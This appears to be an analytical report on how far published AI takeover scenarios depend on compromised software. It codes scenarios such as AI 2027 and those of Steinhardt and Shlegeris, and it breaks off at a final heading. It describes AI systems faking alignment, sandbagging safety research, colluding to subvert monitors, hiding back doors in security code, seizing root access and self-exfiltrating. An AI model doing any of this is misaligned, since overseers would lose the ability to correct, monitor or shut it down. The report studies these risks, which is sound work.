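# How much AI takeover scenarios depend on exploitable software and infrastructure

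## What a takeover scenario is and how computers are broken into

An AI takeover scenario is a published account of how AI systems with goals that people do not share gain decisive power over human affairs. In many of these accounts, the AI breaks into computers, for instance to copy itself to machines outside its developers' control or to disable the tools that would shut it down. Break-ins often depend on mistakes that people made when they wrote or set up the software, and engineers have methods for preventing many of those mistakes. If nearly all important software became secure tomorrow, how much of the danger described in takeover scenarios would remain? A computer scientist once put much the same question to an online forum.

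A takeover scenario can combine steps that require breaking into computers with steps that don't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the problems that very rapid AI progress would create, points out that a company can shut down and update a badly behaving model, much as a carmaker recalls a faulty car. But a more capable system with its own goals might fake agreement with its developers' goals during training and after release so that it could gain power later. By the time anyone discovered this, the system could have made many copies of itself and compromised the shutdown systems. Only compromising the shutdown systems is plainly a break-in. Faking agreement doesn't require one, and copying may, depending on whether the AI already has permission to use the machines it copies itself to.

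### Misalignment, takeover and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. This definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts. The report adds that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

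This can happen without anyone intending to build a hostile machine. Training rewards a system for hitting a measurable target, which may only approximate what the developer wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but didn't make the answers correct more often. A system can also learn the wrong goal from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

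Those failures fall far short of a takeover, and people who worry about takeover usually have something narrower in mind. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of alignment, including one it labels "takeover avoidance". In that sense, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". The fear is that such a system would hide its objective until people could no longer interfere.

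In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales defines a takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. This definition excludes cases where a group of people use AI to seize power for themselves, and cases where AI has made the world so complex that humans can no longer understand or shape it. Power here means roughly anything that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money or control of a widely useful technology.

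Bales also argues that AI gaining power is separate from humanity losing it. AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people (domination), damage people's capacity to build decent lives (incapacitation), or take over the decisions that shape civilisation (disenfranchisement). Most writing on takeover concerns disenfranchisement. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to have extremely strong forms of power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

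In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, adds that an AI takes part in a takeover only if it chooses its plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to one. An AI that blacks out a city by mistake has not attempted a takeover. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith notes that the classic literature focuses on a single superintelligent system with what Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Carlsmith finds such a lead disturbingly plausible if AI improves very fast, but far from certain, because many slightly weaker AI systems would exist alongside the strongest one. Several AIs might also seek power together, or separately at about the same time.

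Loss of control is a wider and looser term. Bengio and colleagues apply it to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Others apply it to much less serious events. In an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, an AI policy practitioner called the term "poorly defined to date". Read literally, it covers even a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions for one that policymakers could apply and found no sufficient consensus, and terms from defence, aviation and nuclear power did not settle the matter. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research distinguishes three grades of severity. Deviation causes harm below the level of a national emergency,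 while bounded loss of control is severe and difficult to contain. Strict loss of control, which includes a completed takeover, is maximally severe and permanent.

For software security, the distinction between active and passive loss of control matters more than the grading. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. Takeover is active by definition. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that in passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI under competitive pressure or out of trust, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively. This can happen without any break-in, because people give the AI its access themselves.

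Takeover scenarios also vary in pace. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts a quick, overt takeover with an accumulative loss of control, in which AI-caused threats and weaknesses build up until some event triggers the loss of control.

Uuk and colleagues point out that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but an unaligned one might also stay under control if the safety measures around it were good enough. Secure software is one such measure, since it restricts what an AI with bad goals can do without changing those goals. Carlsmith calls this "option control", as opposed to "motivation control", and compares the two to how societies deal with crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. In one of his examples, an employee is deciding whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment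 system. Better security doesn't change her motives, but it lowers her chance of success, which makes honest work more appealing by comparison.

### Threat models

A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, by which steps, and what each step requires. A route is one such sequence of steps, from an AI's starting position to decisive power, and a scenario may contain several routes. Bengio and colleagues count the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. Their own outline is general: the AI must have sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

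Two lists of AI properties and capabilities relevant to takeover have no separate entry for breaking into computers, though break-ins can be part of other entries. Uuk and colleagues drew eight properties from published threat models: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting loopholes), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Bengio and colleagues have a similar list of capabilities, which they describe as incomplete. Evading oversight can mean disabling monitoring software, and an AI that replicates needs machines to run on. In each case, a threat model needs to specify whether the AI would have to break in or would already have the access it needed, because a one-word entry such as "replication" leaves this unclear.

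### Four ways into a computer system

A computer system is compromised when someone or something gains use of it without its owner's authorisation. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that makes a compromise possible. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability; Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, a page of course definitions, describes it as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. Security specialists call a vulnerability a zero-day when the product's maker does not yet know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

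Official usage is broader. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *vulnerability* to include weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, notes that vulnerabilities can arise as early as the design phase and as late as deployment. The narrower sense is more useful for asking what secure software would achieve, because better code would not fix a careless procedure for issuing passwords.

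Attackers get into computers in four broad ways.

Attackers can break into a computer through a flaw in its code. Some flaws are memory errors. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a piece of data, and if it accepts more than fits, the excess can overwrite adjacent memory. For example, a phone's photo viewer might mishandle a malformed picture file and, in a bad case, give the sender control of the viewer. Other flaws are logic errors, in which the program does exactly what its author wrote, but the author wrote the wrong rule. An online shop might check that a customer has logged in but not that the invoice on the screen belongs to that customer.

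Programs tend to gain flaws as they grow. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cites research which found that the source code in software systems doubles every 3.5 years on average, and infers in *A method to assess forgivable vs unforgivable vulnerabilities* that the number of defects increases accordingly. If the rate of defects per line stayed constant, a system growing at that pace would have about seven times as many defects after ten years. Only some defects are vulnerabilities, but an attacker may need just one vulnerability to break in.

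**A wrong configuration** means that the software works as its makers intended, but somebody has set it up badly. For example, a company might store its customer records in an online folder and leave the folder open to the public.

**A stolen or leftover credential.** A credential, such as a password or a digital key, proves to a computer that a user is allowed in. If an employee leaves and nobody closes the account, the old password still works. An intruder who steals or finds a working credential can log in because the computer accepts it as valid.

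An attacker can get into a computer system through a person who is deceived or disloyal. Phishing uses deceptive messages or websites to extract sensitive data. For example, an accounts clerk might receive a message that seems to come from the IT department and type a password into a fake login page. A disloyal employee might hand over the same password knowingly.

In practice, attackers combine these methods. For example, they might use a phishing message to get a credential, log in to one machine with it, and then exploit a code flaw on that machine to reach others. People call all of this hacking, so when an AI "hacks" a power company in a scenario, readers can't conclude from that word alone that better code would have stopped it.

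### Access that an owner has granted

Entry into a computer system is a compromise if the owner has not permitted it. Most of the definitions NIST lists for the term involve this lack of permission, for example the disclosure of information to unauthorised persons or the unauthorised modification of a security-related device. Access that the owner has granted is therefore not a compromise, even if it leads to harm.

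Suppose a bank authorises an AI agent to make payments, and the agent makes payments the bank would never have wanted. The payment software received valid instructions from an account with the right to give them, so even flawless software would have carried them out. Bengio and colleagues list permissions of this kind, such as executing code, initiating financial transactions, opening accounts online and communicating with other systems. Owners grant these permissions because an agent is of little use without them. Bales includes the power that people will already have handed to AI systems among the reasons some take a successful takeover seriously.

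Some cases fall close to the boundary of what counts as a compromise. An AI might behave well throughout its testing only to gain control of a company's servers. This is not a compromise, because the company authorised the access, even though it was deceived. If the AI then uses those servers to enter a supplier's network without permission, it has compromised the supplier. If it tricks an administrator into revealing a password that the administrator had no right to share, that is also a compromise, because the owner never agreed to the access. The least clear case is an agent that is allowed to read certain records for one purpose but uses them for another. One of NIST's definitions counts the unauthorised use of sensitive data as a compromise, and a security team would probably treat the agent as it would a rogue employee. But the agent did not have to bypass any safeguards to reach the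 records, so a more secure database would not have kept it out.

### Three remedies

Proposals for making computers secure enough to affect a takeover scenario rely mainly on formal verification, memory-safe languages and hardened infrastructure, which block different ways of breaking in.

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the program must and must not do. It can rule out both memory errors and logic errors in the code, but only those the specification covers. If the online shop's specification does not include the rule that customers may see only their own invoices, the program can pass verification and still show them other people's. The proof also does not rule out configuration errors unless the specification covers the settings, and it does not stop an attacker from stealing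 a password or deceiving a clerk.

A memory-safe language, such as Rust, by default prevents programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch, without requiring programmers to write a specification or a proof. It addresses only the memory errors on the list. It would stop a malformed picture from overwriting neighbouring data in the photo viewer, but it would not stop the shop from showing people each other's invoices.

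Hardening is any change that makes a system more difficult to compromise. Hardened infrastructure is critical infrastructure (power, water, telecommunications, transport, finance) and AI data centres that have been changed in this way. Operators can separate control systems from the public internet, audit configurations, close old accounts, replace passwords with physical keys and require two people to approve a dangerous action. These measures work mainly against configuration errors and stolen or leftover credentials, and they limit the damage that one deceived or disloyal person can do. They don't remove flaws in the code, though they may make those flaws harder for an attacker to reach. Operators can also reduce the permissions they grant to staff and AI agents, which lowers the danger from authorised access but prevents the work those permissions allowed.

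## How many published scenarios run through compromised computers

A takeover scenario depends on hacking if it would fail without any successful break-ins. Many scenarios mention hacking, but counting them would be a poor measure of how many depend on it, because a scenario may list hacking as one option among several or describe an AI that could break into computers but never needs to.

One way to count these scenarios is to split each one into four steps. First, the AI gains independence from its developers, so they can no longer correct it or switch it off. It then gathers resources, such as computing power, money, factories or human helpers. Next, it disables opposition from governments, rival AI systems or the public. Finally, it keeps the power it has gained.

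Compromise gets one of three marks at each step. It is essential if the step, as written, would fail without a break-in. It is helpful if the author offers it as one of several means, or if it only makes the step faster or safer. It is absent if the author describes no break-in or the step relies on access that people have granted. A scenario depends on compromise only if compromise is essential to at least one step. Suppose an AI breaks into a bank's computers and steals money to pay for servers. If theft is its only source of money, the compromise is essential to gathering resources. If the AI also earns plenty from legal freelance work, the compromise is only helpful.

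The marks follow the story as written, so a break-in counts as essential even if a clever AI might have found another way. Only compromises by AI systems count, not thefts by spies or criminals. A back door that an AI hides in a product and later uses to control it counts as a compromise, because the buyer never agreed to it.

### The "race" ending of AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and has two alternative endings. In the "race" ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year for such advanced AI, but they have since moved some of their forecasts later.

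The scenario is a good first test because its AI systems are very good at hacking. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to survive on its own by breaking into servers, installing copies of itself and evading detection. A month later, officials learn that it is only a little worse than the best human hackers and that thousands of copies can work at once. A takeover through hacking therefore looks possible three years before the takeover happens.

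By September 2027, Agent-4 is deliberately working against OpenBrain, but it doesn't try to leave the data centre because it has no reason to. As long as it seems loyal, the company will give it more responsibility and let it design its successor, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to itself. OpenBrain has also put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity, because Agent-4 is very good at hacking and the company fears Chinese spies.

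OpenBrain finds signs of the plot. Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when its overseers add random noise to the model, which suggests it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity show it thinking about deception and takeover more than its tasks would explain. After a whistleblower leaks the evidence, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-5 then helps design the system that monitors it, and one of the monitors is Agent-4, which is colluding with Agent-5.

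Subverting the monitoring could count as a compromise, since the AI systems may well make OpenBrain's computers do things the company never authorised. But they can do so because the company gave them the job of designing and running the safeguards, so compromise is helpful at this step but not essential.

**Resources.** People provide almost all the resources, and no break-in occurs at this step. Agent-5 gets control of OpenBrain's computing power because managers almost always accept its recommendations. The United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

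In "AI 2027", Agent-5 overcomes opposition by winning over officials through ordinary lobbying and office politics. "AI 2027" says the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as politically skilled as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The two systems then reach a secret bargain and present it to their governments as a peace treaty. Agent-5 could also carry out cyberattacks on China for the military, and might blackmail a stubborn official if it were sure of not being caught. The cyberattacks and blackmail are helpful at most, since the rival AI becomes a partner and the officials mostly agree willingly.

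**Holding power.** In 2030 the merged AI releases biological weapons, and its drones kill the survivors. It built both with resources people had let it have.

By this method, the race ending does not depend on compromised computers. If every attempted break-in by an AI failed, the committee would still vote to keep Agent-4, OpenBrain would still adopt Agent-5, and the two governments would still hand over their factories and weapons. In the other ending, humanity avoids a takeover mainly through better insight into the AI. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and, according to AI 2027's summary, switches to a design that preserves the AI's readable reasoning, which makes it possible to catch misalignment as it emerges.

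Poor security affects the race ending in another way, which the marks leave out. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal Agent-2. Before the theft, China's best company was about six months behind OpenBrain. By the time of the committee's vote it is only two months behind, and this is the main argument for carrying on. If OpenBrain had kept Agent-2 secure, the committee might have felt less pressure and been able to pause. Better security could therefore have helped prevent the takeover, even though the AI didn't need to break into any computers.

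### What the scenario's security forecast adds

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how an AI would fare if it did try to take over its own servers. The supplement measures hacking skill by a "hacking horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete in half of its attempts, expressed as the time a top team of five professionals would need. Dean forecast that the horizon of OpenBrain's best internal model would rise from 10 minutes in December 2024 to 5 hours in December 2026, 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 hours in December 2027.

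Dean then estimated the chance of success for three kinds of attempt. In partial subversion, the AI controls enough computing power to run work that nobody monitors, and people can't regain control without shutting the computers down entirely. In full subversion, it controls a whole cluster, including the power controls, so people would have to intervene physically to turn it off. In self-exfiltration, it copies itself to storage outside the sites where its overseers meant it to stay.

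| OpenBrain's best model | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial subversion | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Full subversion | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Self-exfiltration | 1% | 4% | 30% |

These numbers help explain why Agent-4 does not try to escape. In August 2027, a month before the scenario shows Agent-4 plotting, OpenBrain's best model has a 4% chance of succeeding if it tries to escape. A failed attempt would probably also destroy the trust that Agent-4's plan depends on. By December, Agent-5 has much better odds, but it is already on its way to getting what it wants with permission.

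The evidence for the forecast is thin. Dean polled 10 people at an online security session in January 2025 about an AI working in a data centre secure enough to withstand standard operations by leading state hackers. On average, they thought the AI would need a hacking horizon of about nine months to take control of its own server, and about ten months to escape. Dean treated both answers as roughly a year, or 3,000 hours of work, then lowered the AI's chances of success because the scenario assumes even stronger security by the end of 2027.

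For the Chinese company's best model, hacking skill alone implied a 50% chance of self-exfiltration in December 2027. Dean judged that the chance would be only 10%, because the company would by then have security meant to resist a top-priority attack by the most capable states. Some chance remains partly because the AI works inside the data centre, where it can notice mistakes that outsiders would miss. People may also have asked it to write most of the security code, which would let it add hidden back doors. Trust and break-ins are therefore linked in this forecast, since trusting an AI with security work makes a break-in easier.

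### The 12 concrete scenarios in The Loss of Control Playbook

For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They chose works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, including threats, risk assessments and the AI capabilities commonly expected to undermine control. They also added some works they found in relevant passages of other works.

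They then applied three filters. A passage counted as a scenario if it gave a detailed account of the events leading to an outcome, or a detailed argument for how AI could cause it. The scenario also had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, taken from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a US Senate bill and two international expert reports. Forty passed these first two filters. Finally, the outcome had to be specific enough for the reviewers to estimate its economic cost, and only 12 passed.

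A scenario can therefore count as concrete even if it describes the AI's route to power only in the abstract. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives a five-premise argument that AI will probably lead to human extinction by 2100. Stix and colleagues counted it as concrete because they could estimate the monetary cost of extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that valued each life at $50,000.

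The reviewers sorted the 12 scenarios by outcome rather than mechanism, because most had several overlapping mechanisms that were largely impossible to separate consistently. Four scenarios end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, economic disruption, the manipulation of people and a cybersecurity incident. A computer break-in can lead to any of these outcomes, so scenarios other than the cybersecurity incident may also involve one.

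Two of the 12 scenarios depend on compromise under the four-step method, judging by the passages the reviewers quote. In a 2022 story by Shah and colleagues, an AI breaks into other computers to run illicit copies of itself. The copies steal billions of dollars from financial systems and use the money to bribe people into approving the AI's changes to software. In a 2024 story by Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, an AI takes control of the data centre where its developers are training it, escapes through security flaws and copies itself around the world. It then helps terrorist groups make biological weapons. The reviewers classify this story under pandemics, although it begins with the AI compromising computers.

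Compromise helps but is not essential in three more scenarios: a long argument by Joe Carlsmith about power-seeking AI, a story by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux about an AI security product, and AI 2027. In the story, organisations across the United States adopt the product, which treats human delays as a risk and locks the administrators out. Its original access is not a compromise, because the organisations gave it the power to do this. But when they try to remove it, it persists in their firmware and backups, which is closer to a compromise.

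The other seven describe no break-in, at least in the quoted passages. In another story by Kalra and Boudreaux, electricity companies hand much of the grid to AI systems that turn out to pursue the wrong target. In a third, a military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones. Two of the seven are the best and worst endings of a single story about automated companies. Another describes an email assistant that gradually makes people more anxious and distrustful, a harm that falls well short of a takeover. Dung's argument and a passage about an AI secretly preparing a pandemic give little detail about how the AI gets the means to act.

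The two scenarios that depend on compromised computers are not among the four that end in extinction. The reviewers estimate that Shah and colleagues' scenario would cost about $3 billion and that Barnett and Gillen's would cost $14.4 trillion, roughly as much as the COVID-19 pandemic.

The review also excluded gradual human disempowerment because its outcomes are too uncertain. That probably raises the share of scenarios with a computer break-in, since people in gradual scenarios tend to hand over their influence. Dropping the 28 less concrete scenarios could raise or lower that share.

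### Fifteen well-known scenarios

The Playbook's filters leave out some of the most widely discussed accounts of takeover. The researchers Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven such accounts in 2021, distinguishing them by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems come to have the wrong goals. In a follow-up, they compared the decisions and competitive pressures in each account, the abilities the AI would need, and how far people could fix misbehaviour as it appeared.

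Their comparison suggests that break-ins should matter most in the fast scenarios, where a newly built AI starts with almost nothing and has to seize existing infrastructure, so it is more likely to need hacking or persuasion. In the slow scenarios, people have spent years giving AI systems control of factories, money and weapons, so those systems need less skill to take over. In one of these scenarios, the AI systems need no skill at all, because people keep delegating to them until they have lost control.

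Several influential accounts describe slow takeovers. Paul Christiano describes AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Andrew Critch's "production web" is a network of automated companies that people can no longer easily stop. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call their version gradual disempowerment.

Other accounts list hacking as one of several ways to gain power. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts it first in a list of seven techniques and suggests that an advanced AI could probably hack almost any system on Earth. The other techniques are gaining money, persuading or coercing people, gaining wider social influence, developing new technology, improving its own abilities and developing the capacity for destruction. Hacking would help with several of these, for example by letting an AI steal money or take control of military systems, but an AI could also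 pursue each of them without hacking.

The article then tells two complete stories, and neither depends on hacking. One is adapted from Christiano. The other retells a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI behaves perfectly in every safety test and its developers decide to connect it to the internet. It keeps behaving well while secretly finding a way to act without human interference, for instance by making a biological weapon, and then everyone dies.

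Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI and an essay by Holden Karnofsky likewise treat hacking as one of several options. In a scenario by Ajeya Cotra, a company trains a capable model and deploys many copies, which later turn against people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, mentions cyberattacks as a tool for a rogue AI, but in its account people lose control mainly through deception by AI.

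A smaller group of scenarios require break-ins. Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrustworthy AI, describes an AI that takes over the data centre it runs in. In the story that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell in their 2025 book, an AI copies itself out of its developer's computers.

In 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt wrote four short scenarios about a hypothetical AI system from around 2030 with superhuman hacking skills. In one, a user asks the system to collect facts about physics and leaves it running for weeks. It breaks into computers to run more copies of itself, then disrupts power grids, communications and defence systems because it expects people to try to shut it down. In another, a government uses AI in a cyberattack, but some copies start to spread indiscriminately, and people permanently lose the use of their digital devices.

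A third story by Steinhardt, about business competition, is harder to classify. An AI system told to beat its company's competitors develops cheap household robots, and people worldwide buy hundreds of millions of them. Each contains a hidden back door and a mechanism for making poison, so the AI can turn them into an army. The buyers never agreed to this use, so the compromise is essential to the story, but it is unusual because the maker put the flaw there on purpose. The remaining story, in which terrorists steal an AI model and use it to design a virus, is not counted because people are in control throughout.

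Dubber and Lazar (2025) make the most explicit argument for a route through compromised computers in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They argue that states will build AI agents to attack one another's electricity, fuel and water supplies. A state might want such an agent as a threat, or as a "dead hand" that would retaliate even if an enemy had destroyed the state's leadership. If the agent goes out of control, it can keep copying itself, whereas a physical weapon eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar think that this could happen well before superintelligence. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and thought the technology was weakest at making independent decisions about the final goal of an attack.

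The marks and totals below are this report's own coding, not the authors'.

| Scenario | Essential to | Helpful to | What decides the coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | – | independence, opposition | The AI has no reason to escape while people keep trusting it |
| Bostrom, as retold by 80,000 Hours | – | – | The developers connect the AI to the internet themselves |
| Christiano, as retold by 80,000 Hours | – | opposition | Cyberwarfare is one option beside autonomous weapons and hired or coerced people |
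| Critch, production web | – | – | Automated companies grow until people struggle to stop them |
| Kulveit and colleagues, gradual disempowerment | – | – | People lose influence without any open hostility from AI |
| Carlsmith | – | resources, opposition | Hacking is one of several ways to gain power |
| Karnofsky | – | resources, opposition | The AI systems can also earn money and recruit people |
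| Cotra | – | opposition | The company deploys many copies before they turn against people |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | – | opposition | People lose control mainly through deception |
| Shlegeris | independence | – | The AI takes control of the data centre it runs in |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | independence | resources | The AI copies itself out of its developer's computers |
| Steinhardt, collecting information | independence, resources, opposition | holding power | The AI breaks into computers to run copies, then disrupts infrastructure |
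| Steinhardt, business competition | opposition | – | A hidden back door turns household robots into an army |
| Steinhardt, cyberattack | all four steps | – | The AI spreads from device to device and keeps reinfecting them |
| Dubber and Lazar | independence, resources, opposition | – | A military hacking agent spreads beyond its makers' control |

Six of the 15 scenarios depend on compromised computers. In another six, compromise is helpful but not essential, and in three it is absent. Three of the six that depend on it are by Steinhardt, so counting each author or team only once lowers the share to four of 13. If the robots' back door is excluded because the maker built it in deliberately, five of the 15 scenarios depend on compromise.

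Break-ins matter most early on. AIs need them to become independent in five scenarios, to disable opposition in four and to gather resources in three, but to hold power in only one. Some of the scenarios with the most hacking also stop short of a takeover. Steinhardt's runaway cyberattack and Dubber and Lazar's military agents would wreck the systems people depend on, but they wouldn't leave an AI in charge. Steinhardt thought it unclear whether humanity would lose in the story about collecting information.

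### What the count cannot show

Authors write scenarios to illustrate a danger, and nobody has sampled them in proportion to their likelihood, so the totals do not mean that a takeover would have a 40% chance of depending on a break-in. Steinhardt put the chance that something like each of his scenarios was possible at between 3% and 20%, and thought the ones about business competition and the runaway cyberattack were the most plausible.

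Around 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various causes were. On average, respondents gave 16% to a single superintelligent system of the kind Bostrom describes, 18% to Christiano's gradual loss of control, and 16% to a related scenario in which AI systems that seek influence turn on people. They gave 26% to war and misuse and 25% to other causes. Hacking is most likely to be essential in the superintelligence scenario, because it is the only one of the three takeover scenarios in which the AI would have to start from almost nothing. The survey had no question about break-ins, though, and it predates the AI agents of the past few years.

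The scenarios are also not independent. The two stories from 80,000 Hours are versions of Bostrom's and Christiano's, so they don't have their own rows. AI 2027, Carlsmith's argument and Critch's automated companies appear both in the table and among the Playbook's 12, so adding the two totals would count them twice. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworks AI 2027 with two strong competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. Counting every such variation would give more weight to stories that have been reworked more often.

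Many accounts are vague about how an AI would gain power. Dubber and Lazar complain that AI safety researchers mostly try to show that a catastrophe is conceivable, without specifying how a system with bad goals would cause large-scale damage. Some of the marks might therefore change if the accounts were more detailed. Bostrom's story gets no mark for compromise because it barely describes the AI's secret preparations, and a longer version might well include a break-in. According to Dubber and Lazar, Bostrom argues elsewhere in the book that a superintelligent system could outsmart any attempt to contain it.

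Steinhardt moderately lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe after working through the details of the hacking and biological weapons scenarios, which were harder to make work than he had expected. Engineers warned him that running a large AI system on ordinary people's hacked computers might be about 1,000 times less efficient than using specialised hardware. They thought breaking into smaller data centres was more plausible.

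Authors also choose mechanisms that readers will accept. Steinhardt avoided having the AI take over its own data centre, where it could have run millions of copies instead of thousands, because the safeguards there would make it hard to escape notice. The AI 2027 team left out superhuman persuasion strong enough to make anyone believe anything, because they knew many readers would doubt it and weren't sure of it themselves. A scenario may therefore lack a break-in only because its author found another route easier to defend.

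## The view that insecure software is the main opening

Some researchers have argued that an AI trying to gain power would start with insecure computers, or that secure computers could stop it. Counting published stories can't settle whether they are right.

Nick Szabo, who did early work on digital money, was one source of this view. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (Wei Dai, 2012), a post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes an early version in which he says that computer security is the only useful question in this area. His model was symmetric-key cryptography, in which two people use the same secret key to scramble and unscramble messages. If some widely held mathematical assumptions are true, nobody can read the messages without the key, however intelligent they are. Szabo reasoned that if computers could resist malicious software equally well, an AI's intelligence and goals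 would no longer matter.

Dai had once believed something similar, and had written a free library of cryptographic software partly to help protect people against future machine intelligences. Dai changed position because attackers seemed to have the economic advantage in every field of security except cryptography, and even dedicated security programs kept turning out to have holes. Dai also came to think that complete security would have to protect people's goals as well as their property, since an AI might persuade the owner of an impregnable fortress to serve the AI's ends. Szabo then softened the claim slightly, calling computer security one of the two most important subjects, alongside law.

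Szabo combines a claim about what AI would need with a claim about what defenders can achieve. Later writers have mostly argued for only one of the two.

### Seizing the machines the AI runs on

Buck Shlegeris thinks the most likely catastrophic act by an AI is a fairly easy one, gaining full control of the computers it runs on (root access). *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter* (Shlegeris, 2022) describes an AI that is powerful and useful but can't yet manage without people. It takes control secretly, and the staff keep improving it for about a month, unaware that some of what they see on their screens is false. The AI only then becomes strong enough to act openly, by physically securing its data centres and building factories. Shlegeris thinks that if humanity dies, it probably happens at this point.

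Shlegeris contrasts taking over a data centre with a story in which an AI invents molecular nanotechnology and pays a stranger to mix the ingredients. That invention would be an extraordinary scientific achievement. Taking over a data centre only transfers control of machines that already exist, so Shlegeris calls it zero-sum, like stealing a computer instead of building one. An AI whose abilities grow gradually would probably be able to take over a data centre before it could invent nanotechnology.

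Shlegeris assumes only that the AI is in a position where a few small changes would make people lose much of their control, after which it could build up its power through many actions that nobody sees. Supervisors would therefore have to check ordinary work as well as grand plans, because one harmful change to a data centre's code could be enough, even among a million harmless ones. If the AI were powerful enough to take over the world in one action, a slow but trustworthy way to check whether any proposed action would be catastrophic could suffice. People could ask the AI for a few actions powerful enough to save the world, check those and stop there.

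Shlegeris later wished he had described the typical catastrophe as the AI either taking control of its data centre or escaping from it. He came to think the two were about equally likely. On this view, a company would have to stop the AI from escaping as well as from taking control inside.

Secure software would help with much of this, but the danger Shlegeris describes includes more than break-ins. In his story the AI already has permission to write code for the data centre, so it resembles a disloyal employee more than an outside intruder. Formal verification could still catch a hidden back door if the specification ruled it out. But Shlegeris also counts an AI as seizing resources if it spends its makers' money on computers elsewhere, which would not be a break-in if the makers had authorised the spending.

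### Gathering computing power

Another LessWrong contributor worries that an AI could use hacked computers to become far more capable. In this scenario, developers have built an AI at or somewhat below human level, and they decide that giving it enough hardware to become far more capable would be too dangerous. If the AI can break into enough other computers, it can gather that hardware itself. The contributor argues that in some plausible cases, this would turn a manageable system into a superintelligence that people couldn't control, despite the developers' caution.

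The AI wouldn't need superhuman skill to begin a takeover this way. Ordinary criminals already hijack other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, whereas nobody has designed the nanobots in other takeover stories. In a sense, insecure computers therefore add more danger when the AI is weak, because a strong AI would have other options.

The contributor also concluded that someone trying to stop an AI from spreading should worry more about software developers' computers than about phones and personal data, which security research puts a lot of effort into protecting. A reader partly agreed but pointed out that an attacker can use stolen personal data to get into a developer's computer, so defenders need to protect both.

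The weak point is the assumption that more hardware would make an AI much more capable. An AI could use stolen computers to run more copies of itself, but a thousand copies of a mediocre programmer wouldn't be a superintelligence. To become much more intelligent, it might have to train a better successor, which usually requires many chips that can exchange data quickly. Even running a large AI on hijacked home computers would be very inefficient, as Steinhardt's advisers warned. Data centres would be better targets, but a few companies could concentrate their defences there.

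### Infrastructure that requires a proof

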